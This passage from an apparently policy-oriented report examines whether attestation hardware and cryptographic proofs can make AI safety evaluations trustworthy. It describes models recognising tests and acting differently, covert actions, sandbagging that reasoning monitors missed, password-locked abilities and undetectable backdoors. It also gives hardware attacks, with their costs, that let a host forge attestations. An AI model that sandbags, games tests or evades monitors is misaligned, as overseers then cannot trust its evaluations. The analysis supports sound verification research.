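where P_T is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions and P_D how often it occurs in ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the permitted limit is 10%. If ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the model fails a limit that it appeared to meet.

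They also prove that an average score cannot reveal ED. They compare a model that always behaves well in tests and never in use with one that behaves well half the time in both. Both models score 50% on an equal mixture of test and use conditions. On an ordinary benchmark, which contains only test conditions, the first model would score 100% and the second 50%, although the second behaves better in use.

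Recent models can tell tests from real use quite well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 records of the same model's work and asked whether each came from a test. In every group of tests, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of the runs as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The result also held for OpenAI's private tests, so familiarity with published questions cannot explain it. The model seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as a request for a file called solution.py.

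A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about grading or oversight much more often, in 62 to 76% of test runs compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

Li and colleagues gave twelve models a mixture of tests and real conversations. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. The measure is imperfect, because every model rated conversations written by Claude as more real than those written by competing models.

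A model can notice that it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a signal for testing in the internal activations of six open-weight models. In the Olmo family, for which intermediate versions are available, the signal was present before the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that its model mentions being tested at similar rates in most safety evaluations and in real use, but cautions that the model may recognise tests without mentioning them.

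Recognising a test matters to a regulator only if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also reasoned more often about being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and rarer when they introduced it.

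Part of the improvement therefore came from the models' awareness of the test. An attestation could correctly certify the 0.4% and still lead a reader to think the model is better than it is. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that even when this awareness is suppressed, a test differs from real use in many ways, so the experiment does not give the true rate either.

Experiments on Anthropic's models found smaller effects. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that it damped that model's internal signals of test recognition and saw modest increases in its cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than it appears in tests, or that suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting. In the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again found only modest effects on behaviour but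 called the trend worth watching.

Simple changes in framing can also affect whether a model refuses a request. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models and found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when prompts presented a request as hypothetical. They measured 140 framing effects on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Only 21 were statistically significant, but the largest raised compliance by 30 points. Models that were better at detecting tests also tended to be less resistant to framing.

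Williams and colleagues propose a more realistic test. They take real conversations from an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 showed signs of awareness of being tested in these simulated conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. Its frequency estimates can still be badly wrong. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. A million simulated conversations would also probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million.

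### Sandbagging

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This is most concerning in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score can clear a model for release. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* that a developer can train a model to hide chosen abilities unless the prompt contains a password. The weights are then identical in the test and in use, so their hashes match, and only the prompt differs.

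A model might also sandbag without such training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform and evade detection, the systems monitoring its written reasoning did not catch it. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI's fuller report says of a covert attempt, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, wrote that he was "very worried" Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked.

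The experiment shows that Astra could hide poor performance when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Other tests suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in a correction to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behavior fairly easy to see, and said that if later models showed far less of it, METR would worry that training had taught them to avoid detection. A proof that the committed weights gave wrong answers cannot show whether the model could have answered correctly.

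### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible test will find. Their proofs apply to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

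The first construction works for any classifier. The trainer adds a mechanism that changes the model's answer when small details of the input form a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can make such an input, and on everything else the model behaves as before. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find even one input where the altered model differs from the original. By analogy, a chatbot could refuse all 500 harmful prompts in a test and still answer any harmful prompt that carries the signature.

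Someone who examined the weights might notice this mechanism. In the second construction, the trainer tampers with the random numbers that set up the model, which hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. It does not show that a trainer can hide a backdoor from inspectors in a large language model trained in the usual way, and it does not cover backdoors that arise without a malicious trainer.

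A commitment to W also covers the backdoor, and proofs of the test answers would still be valid. Zero-knowledge proofs have a particular disadvantage because they hide the weights from the people who might have spotted the first kind of mechanism.

### How binding could improve the tests

Defenders of binding accept most of these failures but argue that it can help people build and run better tests. The clearest case is contamination. When an evaluator tests a closed model through its ordinary interface, the prompts reach the developer's servers, where someone could save them for training. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, the prompts stay encrypted outside the TEE, so an evaluator can reuse a good set without revealing it. The evaluator can also write the questions after the developer has published H(W), so the developer could not have trained those weights on them.

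Keeping a test secret does little to prevent the other failures. FrontierMath's private problems contained many errors, and GPT-5.2 recognised private tests as easily as public ones. Errors in a secret test may even last longer, since fewer people can check it.

Weak elicitation is a reason to involve more testers, and trusted hardware could let people test a model even if its developer would never give them the weights. Several teams could each try their own prompts on the same committed model. If the TEE gave their code access to the model's activations, they could also repeat the experiments that suppress evaluation awareness, or try a little extra training to bring out a hidden ability. A developer could supply real conversations, without letting the evaluators read them, for a simulation like the one Williams and colleagues ran. These methods would make evaluation awareness and sandbagging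 easier to investigate, though none is guaranteed to detect either.

The developer would still have to agree to the tests. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

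Binding helps most with test errors and scoring rules, because critics can identify exactly what they are criticising. Tying a FrontierMath score to H(D) shows whether it came from the faulty version of the test or the corrected one. If the developer has committed to the transcripts, an outsider with access to them can apply a different scoring rule, as METR did, and see how much the result changes. Schnabl and colleagues propose giving users attested replies, which might also expose a gap between tests and real use, or even a backdoor after someone had triggered it, but only once the model was deployed.

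Outsiders cannot criticise questions they cannot see, so this benefit conflicts with keeping the test secret. An evaluator could resolve the conflict by opening its commitment when it retires a test. Anyone could then confirm that these were the original questions and look for mistakes, but by then a regulator might have relied on the score for years.

Stating the claim more carefully might keep people from reading too much into a verified score, which binding cannot do. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that prints the developer's claim beside a narrower one that the evidence supports. For the refusal test, the narrower claim would be that the model refused 490 of these 500 prompts under test conditions, with no estimate of its refusal rate in ordinary use.

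## Whether trusted hardware holds against the party that owns it

Cloud companies offer TEEs to reassure customers who rent their computers. The customer fears a dishonest administrator or a hacker who has taken over the host, and the cloud company guards its buildings because it would lose business after a theft. In an AI evaluation, by contrast, the developer may own the machine, so the party with a motive to cheat can open the case, swap parts and work on the chips for months without any outsider noticing. Gloria Z adds that under an international treaty, the cheater might even be a state with large intelligence services and influence over the chip makers.

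Intel and AMD each publish a threat model, which describes the attackers their product should resist. Both models exclude people who attach devices to the machine, so neither company claims to stop an owner who does this. Moore, a security specialist interviewed for *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), found the exclusion surprising because, for customers who distrust the host, physical access is "the entire point".

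### Leaks and forgeries

A successful attack can cause a leak, a forgery or both. In a leak, someone reads data that the TEE should hide. A developer that owns the machine already has the weights, but could read the evaluator's secret questions and train its next model on them. If a cloud company or the evaluator owns the machine, it could read the developer's weights. A leak does not falsify a score that the chip has already signed, but it can make the test unreliable for later models.

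Anyone who extracts the chip's signing key can use an ordinary computer to forge a valid attestation for a run that never happened. A dishonest developer could sign the approved measurement, the correct hashes and a made-up score of 490 out of 500, and the attestation would pass every check a reader could make. The developer could also tamper with a real run so that the chip itself signs a false score, which wouldn't require stealing the key.

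Safeguards that stop attackers from impersonating a server may not stop them from reading secrets from its TEE. After an attack in 2025, Meta said that its TEE system for WhatsApp had extra safeguards that would stop attackers from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that they could read secrets from the TEE.

### Attacks that need only software

The host controls the hypervisor and shares the processor with the TEE, which gives it several ways to attack without touching the hardware.

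Side channels are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing or the data it leaves in a cache. Gloria Z's examples are Spectre and Foreshadow, which exploited the way processors guess what a program will do next. Manufacturers could patch such flaws, but researchers keep finding new ones. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software on AMD processors can recover data from a protected virtual machine through the cache. In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft used patterns in encrypted memory to extract a model's weights. Side-channel leaks lead to forgeries only when the leaked data include a signing key.

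The host can also interfere with the computation by sending interrupts to the virtual machine. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor pause a program and run a different routine. If that routine changes a value the program needs later, the program continues with the wrong data. Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues used malicious interrupts to break confidential virtual machines in *Heckler* (2024), one of the attacks cited in *Proof of Cloud* (2025).

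StackWarp, an attack from the CISPA research centre in Germany, has a similar effect. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the host can move a protected program's stack pointer, which the program uses to find its data and its next instructions. The researchers ran their own code inside the virtual machine and recovered a private key from a single faulty signature. In an evaluation, a host could use this attack to change the number of refusals after the chip had measured the software. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released updates for the processor's internal code.

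Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, targets the chip's start-up. A security processor inside AMD chips sets up a table of who may use each part of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Malicious firmware can prevent this while the chip still reports success. The host can then read and change the protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD already treats this firmware as untrusted in its threat model, so it accepted the flaw as a vulnerability and issued updates for Zen 3, 4 and 5. In September, *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only way to corrupt the same set-up and forge reports.

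An update helps a regulator only if the attestation shows whether the machine has it, so AMD's attestation keys depend on the firmware version. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret seed behind these keys from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, again using only software. Someone with the seed could apparently sign attestations that appear to come from a fully updated chip, so a careful regulator might have to reject every chip of that generation.

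A developer with its own servers can use any of these attacks, because it controls the firmware and the hypervisor. A developer that rents a virtual machine from a cloud company normally controls neither.

### Attacks on the memory

A CPU keeps most of its data in separate memory modules. It encrypts the data before sending it over the memory bus, the wires that connect the CPU to the modules. A server's owner can replace a module or insert an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the module and the CPU.

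One attack, memory aliasing, makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The processor blocks access by address, so an attacker who cannot use a protected address may reach the same memory through its alias. BadRAM, disclosed in December 2024, did this with a memory module that reported a false size, according to SecurityWeek's *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections*. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025), in *BadRAM*, put the cost at about $10 and say that one-time access to the module was enough to break AMD's attestation. AMD responded by adding a check for aliases, which Intel's server chips already had.

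In 2025 members of the same team got past these checks with Battering RAM, an interposer that creates the aliases while the machine is running. The device works with older DDR4 memory. According to KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, it costs less than €50, defeats Intel's and AMD's protections and leaves no trace. The researchers used it to obtain Intel's key for certifying attestations and to bypass attestation on fully updated AMD machines.

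Intel did not register a vulnerability, because it had never claimed that its memory encryption would stop attackers with physical access. It recommends an optional integrity check on its newer server chips as extra protection against aliasing. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it plans no fix, for much the same reason.

Other attacks exploit the encryption itself. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server chips use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address encrypts to the same value until the key changes. Suppose a program writes either "refused" or "answered" to one address after each of 500 prompts. Someone watching the bus would see only two encrypted values and, after working out which was which, could read all 500 results. Attackers can use the same weakness to recover a signing key by watching the program that uses it.

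WireTap used this method on Intel servers with DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and yielded a signing key in under 45 minutes. Intel's verification software accepted attestations forged with the key.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to DDR5, the current type of server memory. They built equipment for watching the memory bus from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and say earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted an Intel machine's key for certifying attestations while the machine still had the "UpToDate" status, which is supposed to show that it has all the security updates. The key let them sign any SGX or TDX report without using a TEE. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted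 keys belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine, but did not report obtaining AMD's attestation key.

DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, exploits the lack of a freshness check, without which the CPU can't confirm that it is reading the latest version of its data. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer that drops chosen writes to memory, so the CPU later reads the old data, which still decrypt correctly. For example, if a scoring program replaced a 0 with a 12 and the write was dropped, the program could later read the 0. On Intel TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the cost at under $200 and reports that the effect on AMD's chips was more limited.

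| Attack | Technology affected | Equipment | Effect on attestation | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Broken | AMD added a check for aliases |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX (3rd-generation Xeon), AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Intel key extracted, AMD attestation bypassed | Both: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX (3rd-generation Xeon) | Under $1,000 | Intel key extracted | Out of scope |
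| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX (4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6), AMD SEV-SNP (Zen 5) | Under $1,000 | Intel key extracted | Both: out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Reports forged on TDX | Both: out of scope |
| StackWarp (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP (Zen 1 to 5) | None | No forgery reported | Updates |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP (Zen 5, updates also for Zen 3 and 4) | None | Reports forged | Updates |

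Hardware makers generally patch flaws that software can exploit, but not those that require physical access. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the newer attack does not change the company's position on physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) again says that AMD will not release a fix.

The problem would also be hard to fix. Chuang and colleagues trace it to a trade-off between security and the amount of memory protected. Intel's earlier SGX chips for PCs had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption on server chips to protect up to a terabyte, and large language models need the larger capacity. Intel has told the researchers that an update cannot change the encryption circuits in existing processors, so these machines will remain vulnerable.

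A company that can afford to train a leading AI model can also afford the equipment for these attacks. The attacks require skill, but the company could hire specialists, and several of the research teams have published their designs or code.

### What has been shown against GPUs

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data on the way from the CPU but, unlike the CPU, does not encrypt its own memory, so the weights and prompts are unencrypted there while the model runs. However, this memory is inside the same package as the GPU, so an attacker cannot slip an interposer under it as they could under a removable CPU memory module. According to the paper, the Blackwell generation also encrypts GPU memory, but this was not tested because cloud companies did not yet offer those chips in confidential mode.

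Independent testing is hard. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) describe NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. They had to piece together how it works before they could test whether data stayed protected between the CPU and the GPU. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

Chuang and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration against GPU attestation without breaking a GPU. A GPU's report covers only the device and its firmware, so the CPU's TEE has to attest to the rest, including that the GPU is attached to that machine. The researchers had already forged the CPU's attestation, so they could present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chat interface for a language model with no TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

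They carried out this attack on applications built with dstack, the framework that *Cove* combines with Intel TDX for its confidential benchmark. A developer who ran such a benchmark on its own Intel server could in principle forge the CPU's part of the evidence in the same way. To prevent this, the GPU rather than the CPU would have to sign the statement about the model and the test.

### Putting the machine in someone else's hands

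One defence is to run the evaluation on a machine that the developer cannot touch. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, because someone has to install the interposer. The Ritual employee says that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attacker would need accomplices to bring in the equipment and remove the results, and any of them might talk. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff could still have the necessary access.

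The reader of a score also needs evidence that the machine was in the guarded building. An ordinary Intel TDX attestation shows that a chip is genuine, but not where it is or who controls it. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google did not sign a statement that an ordinary TDX machine was in a Google data centre, although it was working on a way to link the machine to the data centre. Google publishes the firmware file that these machines load, so someone could load it on a server at home and get an attestation that looked the same. A developer could therefore run the test in its own building and claim to have rented the machine from Google.

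Several methods could close this gap:

- Microsoft's Azure adds its own signature, which shows that a virtual machine is running in Azure. Its customers cannot fully check the software that Microsoft places between the chip and their own programs.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets the operator of a data centre sign the identity numbers of its processors. Intel had published the specification but not the tools when the Ritual employee wrote about it, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent.
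- An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a particular processor is under a particular company's control. They must check each processor separately, which would be slow for a large cluster.
- Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved processors in secure locations, with software that refuses to send secrets to any others.

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, on which Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype, already work in a similar way. The Ritual employee does not consider Nitro a true hardware TEE, because it lacks the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's systems and does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. But only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation, so a developer cannot forge one by attacking a server that it owns. If the main concern in an evaluation is that the developer might cheat, this could be a better guarantee than stronger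 encryption on the developer's own machine.

All these methods require trust in whoever has custody of the machine, and TEEs were supposed to make that trust unnecessary. The custodian should also be independent of the developer. Google, for example, both develops AI models and runs a cloud, so testing a Google model on Google's servers would give the developer custody. An independent cloud company could hold the machine instead, though it might hesitate to offend a developer that is a large customer.

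Governments can also pressure a custodian. The Ritual employee discusses national security letters, which let the US government demand records and forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The employee suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell and could be forced to hand them over, but acknowledges that this is speculation. A consumer deciding whether to use a chatbot has little reason to worry about this, but a foreign government relying on the score to verify a treaty might.

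### Inspections, seals and stolen keys

Some developers will not let their weights leave their own buildings. An inspector could visit and look for interposers, but would also have to make sure that nobody used one before or after the visit. DDRop's board takes only minutes to install and runs at the memory's normal speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they were bulky and had to slow the memory down. If the attack yields a signing key, the developer can remove the interposer and continue forging results on another computer.

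An inspector therefore needs to know the machine's whole history. The inspector could take a new server straight from a supplier, seal it, and monitor the seals with cameras and alarms until the evaluation ends. Gloria Z considers cameras and locked cages useful against a rogue employee in an ordinary data centre. They are less reassuring when the company itself controls the cameras, so the inspector would need to control them, as in MIRI's proposal for a sealed and guarded area.

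Intel offers a partial remedy for a server that the developer has already used. A factory reset gives the machine a new identity number. An inspector could reset and examine the machine, seal it, and only then endorse the new number. Attestations with the old number would no longer match a valid endorsement, so a key stolen earlier should not be enough to forge a valid attestation. This depends on the endorsement system that Intel had specified but not fully released.

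Revoking stolen keys works only if someone discovers the theft. A cloud company that finds an interposer has reason to report it, but a developer that attacked its own server does not. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine with a perfect security status, and nothing in later signatures made with that key would have revealed the theft. A public log of attestations helps less against the developer than against an outside thief. The log shows when a result was published, but the developer could have extracted the key long before.

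Revoking whole generations of chips would be safer, but it would leave a regulator with hardly any machines, because almost all current server TEEs are vulnerable to physical attacks. The regulator could instead set a minimum firmware version to exclude unpatched software flaws, and rely on seals or a custodian to prevent physical attacks.

Even a perfectly sealed machine depends on the chip maker to guard its keys, which Gloria Z regards as the hardest part of TEEs to accept. Researchers are developing a way to derive each key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, so the maker does not have to store it. The Ritual employee expects this research to take years. Gloria Z is more hopeful about stopping attacks on the chips themselves and thinks years of testing and more open designs could prevent most of them.

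### Requiring attestations from more than one vendor

If a regulator accepted a score only with attestations from both an Intel machine and an AMD machine, a developer would have to forge both to fake a score. Breaking either machine would still expose the test questions.

Suppose that a developer has a 10% chance of breaking each vendor's protection, that the two chances are independent, and that a break allows both a leak and a forgery. With both vendors required, the probabilities are

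P(forgery) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%
P(leak) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

A third vendor would lower the chance of forgery to 0.1% and raise the chance of a leak to about 27%. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the same trade-off for machines run by different companies. Adding operators makes a false result more likely to be exposed, since one honest operator is enough, but each operator who holds a secret could also leak it.

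In practice the chances are not independent. Intel and AMD both use deterministic memory encryption without a freshness check, and Battering RAM defeated attestation on both with the same kind of device. If every successful attack worked on both vendors, adding the second machine would leave the chance of a forgery at 10%. More recent evidence is mixed. TEE.fail and DDRop allowed forgeries on Intel, but their discoverers reported none on AMD, while Fabricked and *Mior* forged AMD's reports through software. Requiring both vendors would force a cheat to combine different attacks and would probably help, though by less than the calculation suggests. It would help more if the two machines had different custodians, since a developer that owned both could take its time attacking them.

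Combining an Intel CPU with an NVIDIA GPU does not provide this protection, even though both companies sign attestations. The two chips do different parts of the same job, and Chuang and colleagues needed only a forged CPU attestation and a genuine one from some other GPU to defeat the combination. Using Intel and AMD together would not satisfy every government either, because both companies are American. Gloria Z thinks treaty parties would probably not accept relying only on vendors from one country.

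Another option is to reduce the harm from leaks instead. A system can split secrets among several machines so that none has the whole, but computing on the pieces is slow. If the evaluator writes new questions after the developer has committed to the weights and uses them only once, a developer that reads them during the run gains little unless it can also forge the result. The developer can also protect the weights by keeping both machines in its own building under an inspector's seal. The regulator could then require several vendors mainly to protect against forgery, but the evaluator would have to write new questions for every evaluation.

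## What cryptographic proofs cost for the largest models

Attacks on memory modules or firmware cannot make a false cryptographic proof pass verification, so a developer can make proofs on its own servers, without seals or a custodian. But proofs need much more computing time than a TEE does. In the least favourable measurements, a TEE adds an overhead of about a fifth to GPU work, while the fastest provers with published code take 41 to 94 times as much GPU time as an ordinary run of the model over the same text.

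### From zkLLM to the systems of 2026

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters. According to Solberg, zkLLM, which appeared the same year, could prove an inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In 2025, zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues, took about 22 seconds to generate a proof on a CPU, but for GPT-2, a far smaller model.

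Two other projects mainly extended the range of models a prover could handle. ZKTorch, the compiler by Chen, Tang and Kang, builds a proof for a new model from ready-made proofs for single operations. DeepProve covers every layer of GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2, up to the choice of the next token. On its project page, *deep prove*, its developers call it the first system to prove a language model's full inference.

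The table compares the systems with available speeds. A large model may use only some of its parameters for each token, so the second column gives the number used per token. zkLLM's developers reported the time listed for it; Anchuri and colleagues measured 388 seconds on their computer.

| System | Model (parameters used per token) | Text | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Weights hidden |
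|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B (7 billion) | One inference | 620 s | 183 KB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One inference | About 22 s on a CPU | – | – | Yes |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick (16 billion) | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | – | – | – |
| Attestable | – | Up to 16,000 tokens | 53 to 77 tokens per second on one H100 | – | – | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (16 billion) | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221 s on one H100 | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s per request | Yes |
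| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one RTX PRO 6000 | 141 MB | 19 s | No |

Later systems are faster partly because they use smaller numbers. zkLLM and zkGPT calculate modulo a prime of about 255 bits, which is large enough to hold any value in the model. A GPU works on 32-bit words, so it must split each of these numbers into eight words, and one multiplication becomes dozens. FlashProve uses a 64-bit prime. Sable's 31-bit prime fits in one word, but Solberg had to prove limits on every value to keep it from wrapping around. He calculates that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token. Newer GPUs probably account for part of the speedup.

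The later proofs are also much larger. zkLLM's proofs are short because it uses a commitment based on elliptic curves, while FlashProve and Sable use hash functions and error-correcting codes. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that FlashProve's approach would also resist quantum computers. A regulator that expects to rely on a commitment for many years might accept a 19-megabyte proof in exchange for that resistance.

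### FlashProve

Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the blockchain company StarkWare published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400.7 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many parallel blocks and uses 16.15 billion parameters, or 4% of the total. The team took a version that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight and rewrote it as an integer model.

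The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes. Each client downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment once. The provider then answers requests as usual and proves its answers later in batches. Since the prover already has the finished text, it can process all the tokens together, as a model does when it reads a prompt. It loads the weights from the computer's main memory one section at a time, so a single 80-gigabyte GPU is enough for a model of this size. According to Help Net Security, the computer also needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

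The prover processes many more tokens per second when it batches requests. With one request at a time, it handled 17.4 tokens per second, or about a minute for a full request of 1,024 tokens. With 24 requests, it handled 111 tokens per second and finished the batch in 221 seconds, or 9.2 seconds of GPU time per request. A batch of 64 was only 11% faster, and the developers consider it unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. An evaluator normally has hundreds of answers to prove and can wait a few minutes for them, so the result for 24 requests is more relevant than the result for one.

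The commitment can be used for only a limited number of batches, because FlashProve has a limited supply of the random masks that hide the weights. Solberg puts the maximum at 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, which would take one GPU nearly five years to prove.

Proving with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, needed on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. But the comparison covers only prompt processing, as Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. By these figures, vLLM would process a batch of 24 requests in about three seconds of GPU time. Generating answers takes longer per token than processing prompts, so proving an evaluation with long answers would take less than 72 times as much GPU time as running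 it.

Several limits matter for a safety test. The prompt and answer together can contain at most 1,024 tokens. The model must be a mixture of experts and must always pick the most likely token. The proof hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae adds that an observer might learn something about the weights by timing the prover, a risk that Anthropic did not address in this version. A developer could reduce that risk by publishing all the proofs together after the test.

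By default, each proof also checks only the token that follows the text in the window. That is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter. For a 300-token refusal, one proof would show only that the model would have chosen the last token after reading the first 299, which a dishonest developer could have written by hand. Checking all 300 tokens this way would take 300 proofs and about 46 minutes of GPU time.

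An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer in one proof, and the researchers found no measurable difference in speed. The setting allows for floating-point rounding by accepting some tokens that the integer model did not rank first. A regulator using it would have to decide how much an answer can differ from the integer model's top-ranked tokens and still count as the model's.

Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype. The code is public, but its developers do not maintain it, so anyone who wanted to use it for official evaluations would have to maintain it themselves.

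### Sable

Solberg published Sable in the same month. It handles longer texts, up to 16,384 tokens in the tests. Each proof covers a complete answer: every token, the stopping rule and, if the model samples at random, the choices that follow from a fixed seed. In the formula for R, this covers all of Run for one prompt, including s.

The main difficulty is memory. A run of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B produces about 600 billion numbers that the prover has to commit to. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes. Sable therefore goes through the model twice, keeps the details of only one layer at a time and recalculates what it has discarded. This reduces the main memory it needs to 188 gigabytes.

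On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, Sable proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with the integer model in his own serving software, which takes about two seconds for this sequence. FlashProve's ratio of 72 to 94 is based on a different serving program and number format, so Sable's lower ratio does not show that it is the more efficient prover.

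Solberg's comparison of proving time per parameter used is more informative. By that measure, FlashProve takes about as long as Sable on models that use all their parameters for every token, even though FlashProve also hides the weights. FlashProve is faster on mixtures of experts. Sable needed 84.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. It took almost as long as it did for Qwen2.5-32B. Per parameter used, FlashProve's proofs of Maverick took between a sixth and an eleventh as long as Sable's proofs of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

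Longer texts cost disproportionately more because of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that work. Solberg's timings show the effect: four sequences of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds together, while one sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398. The number of tokens is the same, so the extra 145 seconds come from attention. Together with the 92.5 seconds for a single sequence, these timings fit the formula

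T ≈ 39 + 10.1 × N + 0.72 × Σn²

where T is the time in seconds, N is the total number of tokens in thousands, and n is the length of each sequence in thousands. With three timings and three unknown numbers, the formula is bound to fit, so it is only a rough guide. But it puts attention at 193 of the 398 seconds, which agrees with Solberg's statement that attention is about half of the work at that length. For a transcript of 131,072 tokens, it predicts nearly four hours, about nine-tenths of it for attention.

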